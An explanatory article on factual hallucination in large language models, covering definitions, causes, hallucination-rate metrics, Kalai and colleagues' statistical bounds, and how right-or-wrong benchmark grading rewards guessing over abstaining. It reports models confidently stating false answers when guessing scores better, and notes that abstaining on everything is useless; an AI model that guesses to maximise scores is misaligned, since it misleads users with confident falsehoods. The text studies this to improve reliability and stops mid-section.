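# Factual hallucination in large language models: self-alignment, external memory and the evidence on reliability

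## What factual hallucination is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Some of what it writes is fluent, specific and false. This is usually called hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

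The model gave a different wrong date each time, even though the prompt allowed it not to answer. This looks much more like guessing than like an error learned from one bad source, which the model would presumably have repeated. Newer models did no better on a similar question. In November 2025 the same group asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports three different wrong expansions, including a "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and an investment fund listed in New York.

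### False about the world, or false to the source

A factual hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model makes about the world. OpenAI's plain-language article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucination in nearly the same way. A faithfulness error, by contrast, is a statement that contradicts the text in the model's prompt or is not supported by it.

An answer can be factually correct and still be unfaithful to its source. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a passage about plastic pollution harming marine life and ocean ecosystems. Asked what harms plastic pollution does, a model answers that it disrupts recycling in cities. That may well be true, but the passage doesn't mention it, so the answer is unfaithful. An answer can also be faithful but false, as when a model accurately copies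 a wrong date from a document. This second case limits attempts to cure hallucination by giving models documents, because the answers can then be only as good as the documents.

The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from research on tasks such as summarisation, where there is always a source text to compare with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something, true or false, that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. In Alansari and Luqman's example, naming Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* is intrinsic because the reference text names someone else. Naming the right author and adding that she finished the manuscript in 1797 is extrinsic if the reference text doesn't give that date, even if the date is correct.

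*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the terms later changed from "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to "factuality" and "faithfulness", and then to a revised version of the older pair in *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests. *HalluLens* compares extrinsic claims with the model's training data and treats factual accuracy as a separate matter. Under that definition, a model that repeats a popular misconception from its training data would be wrong without hallucinating.

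Researchers still have no agreed definition of hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they also surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues would reserve the word for confident errors, so "I'm not sure, but maybe June" would not count. This narrower definition is useful in practice because a confident error, unlike a hedged one, gives the reader no sign that it needs checking.

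### Training, confidence and declining to answer

Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training. Developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. None of the text is labeled as true or false.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Reducing false statements is often one of the aims, and post-training makes them less common but does not eliminate them.

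A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A model can be well calibrated without having any knowledge of the answer. For example, a model that assigned every date in the year an equal chance of being Kalai's birthday would be well calibrated.

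Abstention is declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but is useless. More knowledge does not necessarily make it easier to decide when to abstain. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori: a small model with no knowledge of the language can decline, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

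### Two senses of "memory"

Researchers use "memory" for two different places where a fact can be stored. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in people and machines, calls the first parametric memory, meaning the facts a model's weights hold after training. Training compresses text into probabilities, and the model reconstructs a fact from them each time it answers, instead of looking up a separate entry like a spreadsheet row for a person's birthday. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so they hold no information about later events.

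External memory is any store of information outside the model's weights, such as documents, a database, the web or notes from earlier sessions. The most common way to use one is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the store for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Developers can correct or update the store without retraining the model, and readers can trace a claim back to a passage.

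Scholarly references have been a prominent source of hallucinations, even though most titles appear many times in training text because academics publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

With external memory, a model doesn't have to recall a fact, but it still has to use the retrieved passage correctly. The passage can affect the answer only through the context window, the text that the model processes at one time, and Liang and colleagues note that models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of that window than to its middle.

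### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model can answer a factual question wrongly for at least three reasons: it never learned the fact, it learned the fact but failed to produce it, or it failed to use a fact given in the prompt. The wrong answer can look the same in all three cases.

The model probably never learned the birthday, or barely saw it in training. Rare facts like this lead to errors, and the mathematics of why is a separate topic.

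Researchers have also documented models failing to produce facts they have learned. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal states could distinguish these errors from errors of ignorance moderately well. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined cases where the model is also highly certain of its wrong answer. The most detailed measurements come from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. In their example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

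Calderon and colleagues tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the statement or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded on either task in more than half of its gradable responses. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed, and required the model to succeed on all four. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and still failed on 11–12% when allowed to generate intermediate text ("thinking") before answering.

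Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since a fact counts as stored after one success but as recalled only after four. Wikipedia is also an easy test, because developers are likely to favour it in training. But the scoring cannot explain the difference between popular and obscure facts, because both were scored the same way. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored obscure ones. Many errors about obscure facts, at least in the largest models, therefore seem to be failures of recall.

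Kim and colleagues use a simpler test. They reword the question, vary the instructions and sampling settings, add no hints, and see whether the right answer ever appears. If it does, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If it never does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. About ten rewordings are enough for fairly stable labels. Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, supply around a hundred words of the original article, so the same fact could count as stored on one test and inaccessible on the other. Whether a fact is classed as never learned therefore depends partly on how hard the researchers tried to elicit it. The semantic illusion label is also somewhat uncertain. In the two models that Kim and colleagues examined most closely, the typical semantic illusion was corrected on only 13–17% of rewordings, and a few of those right answers may be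 lucky guesses.

The remaining cause is that the model ignores or alters information in the prompt, which produces the faithfulness errors described above. If that information was accurate, the answer may also be a factual hallucination.

Models also learn falsehoods from false text and make mistakes that have little to do with stored facts. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, because language models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

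The right remedy depends on the cause. If the model never learned a fact, the fact has to come from outside. Developers can train a larger model or use more text. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (weights) cut the share of facts not stored from 85% to 23%. Alternatively, the system can consult an external memory when it receives a question. If neither approach provides the fact, the model should abstain. Self-alignment means post-training a model on its own outputs after the model or an automatic check has ranked or scored them. It can teach the model to abstain, but it cannot supply a fact that none of those outputs contains.

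When a model has learned a fact but fails to produce it, self-alignment can draw on the model's own attempts, some of which may be right. Thinking before answering also helps. In models built for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5–20% of those not stored. Looking the fact up would also work but may be unnecessary. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 15% of the papers concluded that a model needed external knowledge, and most of these had never checked whether rewording the question would be enough.

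If the prompt already contains the right passage, retrieving more is unlikely to help and may make the useful one harder for the model to find. The remedy has to address how the model uses the text, by supplying fewer and better-placed passages, rewarding the model in training for sticking to the source, or checking the finished answer against it.

The match between cause and remedy is only a tendency. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, confabulations remained the hardest errors to correct, even with external knowledge.

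### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Suppose a model gets 57 of 100 questions right, gets 37 wrong and abstains on 6. Its hallucination rate is 37% as a share of all the questions, 39% as a share of the 94 it attempted, and 86% as a share of the 43 it did not get right.

All three calculations are in use. OpenAI calculates the hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all questions. Terven and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted ones and call the result selective risk. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a factual recall test called *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) and divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

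The example is close to a real result. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on its test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That works out to 37 wrong answers and 6 abstentions per 100 questions, although the 6 may include some partial answers. The 86% means that when the model did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about six times in seven. It does not mean that most of what the model wrote was false.

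The table compares the example with two OpenAI models, using the company's published results on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. The percentages in the last two rows are calculated from those results.

| | Worked example | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained, per 100 questions | 57 / 37 / 6 | 22 / 26 / 52 | 24 / 75 / 1 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 37% | 26% | 75% |
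| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 39% | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 86% | 33% | 99% |

The worked example and the SimpleQA results come from different question sets, so the columns can't fairly compare models, but they show that the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. GPT-5-thinking-mini's wrong answers make up a smaller share of all questions than the worked example's, a larger share of attempted questions, and a much smaller share of questions not answered correctly.

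Someone deciding whether to believe a model's answer needs to know wrong answers as a share of the questions it attempted. Wrong answers as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly are a better measure of how readily it guesses, but a poor guide to how often a user will meet a falsehood. A model that answered 98 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other two would have a hallucination rate of 100% by Artificial Analysis' formula and 2% by OpenAI's.

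## Why learning from text produces false statements

A model that learned only from true statements would still produce false ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove this for the base model, meaning the model after pretraining and before post-training. They show that a model that does badly at recognising valid text must also do badly at producing it, unless it is poorly calibrated. Their error rate is the share of all the model's outputs, including abstentions, that are false.

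### The Is-It-Valid test

Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible pieces of text that a model might produce into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then define a test called Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to label each item as valid or not. Half the items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random, each with an equal chance.

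A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every piece of text. The rule is to label an item valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. That threshold is the probability each error would get if the model spread its whole output evenly over the errors. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the rule gets wrong, and the main result ties it to what the model writes:

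error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

Here δ (delta) is a calibration term that measures the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The rule can make two kinds of mistake, and the proof covers each separately. The first is accepting an error, which happens only if the model produces that error with a probability above the threshold. Errors together make up half the test items, so each has a weight of half the threshold. The model's probability of producing the error is therefore at least twice what the mistake adds to the misclassification rate.

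Suppose instead that the rule rejects valid text because the model has given it too little probability. The share of the model's output that falls below the threshold equals the share of the training text that does, to within δ. Each valid item below the threshold has at most the threshold probability, so valid text can account for only a little of this output, and the rest must be errors.

The bound can be close to the model's actual error rate. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that has to name a date gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The ratio of valid answers to errors is 1/364, and δ is zero because no date is above the threshold. The error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 = 363/364. The actual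 rate is 364/365, and both round to 99.73%.

The same bound holds for a model that answers a range of questions, with the fraction now equal to the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any question. That fraction is 1 for true-or-false questions, which makes the bound useless for them. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

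### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

A model with a large δ can avoid errors despite the bound. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but that sentence makes up very little of the training text. A model that recites training documents at random also makes no errors, but it never produces valid text outside its training set. Both are poor models of language, and pretraining pushes a model away from such behavior.

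Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to real text. Suppose a model puts 70% of its output above the threshold, but only 60% of real text lies there. Slightly shrinking every probability above the threshold, then rescaling all the probabilities so they add up to 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ under this adjustment. If δ isn't zero, the loss is not at a minimum, and a simple adjustment like this one can still lower it.

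This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, which seems safe for large networks. It requires much less than full calibration, because δ concerns a single threshold. Someone with access to the training text could check δ by comparing the share of that text above the threshold with the share of the model's output above it.

Kalai and colleagues give less direct evidence. They cite OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Calibration on four answer options is a different quantity from δ, but the charts fit the prediction that later training can make a model less calibrated.

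### Facts that follow no pattern

Calculating the bound requires knowing how often a model would fail the Is-It-Valid test. This is easiest to work out for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule connects to other facts. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast them with systematic facts such as 17 < 252395. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to a pair it has never seen.

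The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the training data consists of ten sentences giving birthdays, with five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for two other people. The singleton rate is two in ten, or 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

The singleton rate estimates how much a sample has missed. This is called the Good-Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who devised the method, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If we pick one of the ten sentences at random, there is a two in ten chance that none of the other nine mentions the same person, because two of the ten are singletons. The chance that the next sentence is about somebody new should be about the same.

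The second step of the proof, which Kalai and colleagues also publish in full with their 2026 paper, uses the fact that training reveals nothing about an unseen birthday. One can therefore imagine somebody choosing the true date at random after training has finished. Whichever dates the model's rule accepts, it will on average get half of the test wrong for that person. Doubling this, as the main bound does, gives an error rate about equal to the share of questions that are new, which the singleton rate estimates. With N training examples, the full result is:

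error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (fewest possible errors) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full theorem gives a weaker guarantee because it subtracts other terms from that 20%. For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and the sampling term depends heavily on N. The table gives the minimum for a singleton rate of 20%, before subtracting δ. Its last column comes from the other half of the theorem, which describes a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen and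 picks a date at random when it answers about anyone else.

| Training examples about birthdays | Sampling term | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Maximum for the memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With 20% singletons, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for a hundred million. As the number of examples grows further, the minimum approaches about 19.5%, slightly below the singleton rate.

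Much of the shortfall at a million examples arises because Kalai and colleagues replace several small terms in the proof with one larger, simpler term. Keeping the smaller terms raises the minimum to more than 15%. The published formula therefore guarantees a minimum of 8%, but that figure is probably not a good prediction of what a model would do.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions that person. Users who mostly ask about obscure people should expect more errors than the formula gives.

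### The earlier version of the bound

Kalai and Vempala had already proved a similar result without questions or abstentions, for a model that simply generates text. Each document in their setting states at most one fact, the training text contains no falsehoods, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. They also assume regularity, which means that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. With n documents, and again with a probability of at least 99%, their bound is:

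hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7 ÷ √n

The last term lowers the bound by less than one percentage point at a million documents, so this bound needs far less data than the later one. But the term before it lowers the bound by 300/364, or about 82 points, which makes it useless for birthdays. The bound suits statements with very many false variants, such as who ate what, where, when and why. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts of this kind appear only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the posts of this kind that it generates.

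They draw the opposite conclusion about scholarly references. Most of these are not singletons, so there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false ones, and something else must cause them. The singleton bound also doesn't explain the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured, because it covers only facts that a model had little or no chance to learn, and the models had stored these.

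More text does not necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which could turn some repeated facts into singletons.

### Other causes of error

Kalai and colleagues list further causes, some of which the Is-It-Valid bound also covers. One is a model too weak for its task, such as the trigram model, common in the 1980s, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model can't use the pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". It therefore gets at least half of the completions wrong, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues attribute the letter-counting mistakes described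 earlier to the same cause.

False statements in the training text are another cause. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text in their proofs to show that errors arise even then, and they expect real error rates to be higher because real training text contains false statements. Post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Errors can also come from questions unlike anything in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in that text and may lead some models to answer wrongly. Other questions have a definite answer that no feasible computation can find. For example, a model can't reliably decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key. A calibrated model may still guess at such questions, even though "I don't know" is a valid response.

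### Experiments on the theory

Testing the bound directly requires controlling how often each fact appears in the training data, which is hard to do with a commercial model. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) instead used bigram models, very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They took film records from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records were repeated. They trained each model on 10,000 records and had it generate 10,000 new ones.

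The share of false records rose in a roughly straight line, from about 0% when no fact was a singleton to about 50% when every fact was. This supports the prediction that errors increase with singletons, but not a one-for-one match between them. The result is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns chose not to fit an exact formula because the coefficients changed with the model and the data. Some of the errors must also come from the weakness of bigram models, since models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less.

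Miao and Kearns's second experiment tested the calibration term. If calibration forces a model to make errors, some kinds of miscalibration should reduce those errors. They fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies and repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about the repeated examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the drop was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. This is better evidence for the theory than the correlation, because the singleton rate stayed fixed while the calibration changed. The journal's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

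Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a different cause: a common association in the training text overrides the information in the question. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. For instance, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, with the added fact that the person did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein because "special relativity" appears so often next to "Einstein" in its training text.

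Hu and colleagues put 2,925 such questions to models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, with web search turned off. When the models saw only the two names as options, they answered between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. On another 500 questions about everyday choices, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. One example from the paper is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

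These results show that the singleton bound, which concerns missing knowledge, can't be the whole explanation, though they neither confirm nor refute the bound itself. The rates don't indicate how often models make these errors in ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues designed the questions to mislead them. Their mathematical account is less convincing than their experiments because it assumes that once a question has narrowed the choice to two candidates, its wording doesn't affect which one the model favors. Given that assumption, it follows almost by definition that the choice depends on how often each candidate appeared in training.

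### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of hallucination if people use it as a general problem solver. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth function" that gives the correct output for every input. They use results from learning theory to show that no model can learn every function a computer can compute.

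Proofs of this kind rest on a diagonal argument. They list all the possible models, then define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second question, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong on at least one question. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) states as a corollary that a model cannot remove all its hallucinations by its own means, such as step-by-step reasoning, so it needs outside help such as retrieval or human checking.

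The diagonal argument proves that errors exist, but not how common they are. A model that was wrong about one question in a trillion would satisfy the theorem. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes the middle position stated in its title. Kalai and Vempala's bound is more informative about how often errors occur. *Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in the bound: that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all, and that it does so at a rate close to the share of facts missing from its training data. Only the second claim has practical consequences.

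Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers. It can give, for example, the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to everything it can't look up or calculate. Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala also say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because post-training can trade calibration for fewer errors.

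Both sides can be right because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists, so abstaining can't help. If a hallucination has to be a false statement, an abstention doesn't count as one. The reply then succeeds, and Xu and colleagues have shown only that no model can answer everything correctly. Kalai and colleagues agree with that conclusion, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

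The system with the calculator is hardly a language model, though, and it is accurate because it attempts so few questions. How many right answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how good its guesses would have been. A guess at a birthday the model never saw is right once in 365 times, so abstaining loses almost no right answers. Similarly, in the SimpleQA results in the previous section, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini but gave only two fewer right answers per 100 questions. The comparison is rough because these are different models.

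A model that abstains misses more true statements when unseen statements follow a partial pattern. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that under the regularity assumption, a model has almost no chance of saying something both new and true. They instead assume a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If half of the frontier statements a model produces are true, it makes one discovery for every hallucination. A rule against uncertain statements would prevent the discoveries as well as the hallucinations.

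Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. Models whose training data had a higher singleton rate made a larger number of correct proposals that could not have appeared in that data. This supports the idea that singletons drive novelty, but the experiment measured discoveries and not hallucinations, so it doesn't show how many errors accompany that novelty.

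Kalai and colleagues cite more general theoretical work on this trade-off by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues. It studies an idealised task in which an algorithm sees examples of an unknown language and has to produce more of it. For many collections of possible languages, an algorithm that goes beyond its examples must either produce invalid strings or fail to cover all the valid ones.

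Limiting a model to a narrower range of output does not always prevent hallucination. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for any hallucination rate above zero, there are collections of languages for which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, however little of the language its output covers. The task requires the algorithm to keep producing strings, so the result does not apply to a model that can decline to answer.

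## Why false answers survive later training

The bounds in the previous section apply to the base model. Post-training makes its false answers less common, but Kalai and colleagues argue that some survive because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Other researchers have studied fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know, and what happens inside a model when it answers or declines.

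### Right-or-wrong grading

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, and the proof takes two lines:

1. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while an abstention earns 0.
2. One of the finitely many plausible answers must be right, so at least one has p above 0, and giving it beats abstaining.

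A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Over 3,650 questions, a model that always guessed would score about 10 points and make about 3,640 false statements, while a model that always abstained would score zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that even for models with web search, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search finds no clear answer.

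To see how common this grading is, they examined ten benchmarks featured on four prominent leaderboards (public rankings of models) in June 2025. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming tasks (SWE-bench), where a software patch either passes the tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, but a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a false answer.

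This survey is small and covers only the most visible tests. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam, another of the ten, also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this is no substitute for counting hallucinations. A model that answered every question wrongly while stating 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score. It is unclear how much a programming test affects the way a model answers factual questions, since a failed patch isn't really a false statement about the world.

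A model that guesses can score slightly higher on accuracy than a more cautious one, as the earlier SimpleQA figures showed. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two such models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, first giving them only the question and then adding an instruction to make a best guess.

| Percentage of SimpleQA questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
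| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so the older model had led only because it guessed more often. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per 100 and got about 6 more right, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct.

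### Charging for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. The test states a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). The average score from giving an answer that has probability p of being right is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer only when its probability of being right is above t. The table gives the penalties and the average scores for three levels of confidence.

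| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 preprint wrongly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, when its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3. The peer-reviewed version, which *Nature* published in April 2026, has the correct figure.

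The same incentive can be described as a reward for abstaining. If an abstention earns t points and an error earns nothing, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is above t. The *Nature* paper mostly uses this version because it is easier to follow. With 75% credit for abstaining, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Penalties for errors are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues would also state the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric", and do so in the benchmarks that developers already care about. Even a good new hallucination test would have little effect if better-known tests kept rewarding guesses.

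The argument for stating the penalty for a wrong answer is that the harm from an error depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually matters less than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. If a benchmark deducts three points for an error but doesn't state this, a model tuned for a one-point penalty will do badly even if its estimates of its own accuracy are excellent. If the penalty is stated, one model could in principle do best at every penalty level.

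Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so an open rubric measures behaviour under an unusual instruction. They also note that grading answers as right, wrong or abstained has no category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess...".

### The experiment in *Nature*

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether an open rubric would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used a simple method in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

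The consistency check was tested on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models. The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Scoring | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated, no penalty | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
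| Rule stated, no penalty | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Rule stated, penalty of 1 | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy (top row), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it removes many false answers. When the rule is stated, the check raises every score, including at the higher penalties of 3 and 9.

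The second row shows that the penalty alone makes the check worthwhile, even if the model is never told about it. Stating the rule changes whether the check is worthwhile only when there is no penalty, and that comparison is not exact because the check itself changes. With no penalty, the stated rule tells the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues used a check in which the model picks the better of its two answers, which unsurprisingly helps a little.

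Stating the rule changed how the models behaved even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

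A model could abstain more under an open rubric because it compares its confidence with the threshold, or just because the prompt mentions abstaining. Two other experiments help distinguish these explanations.

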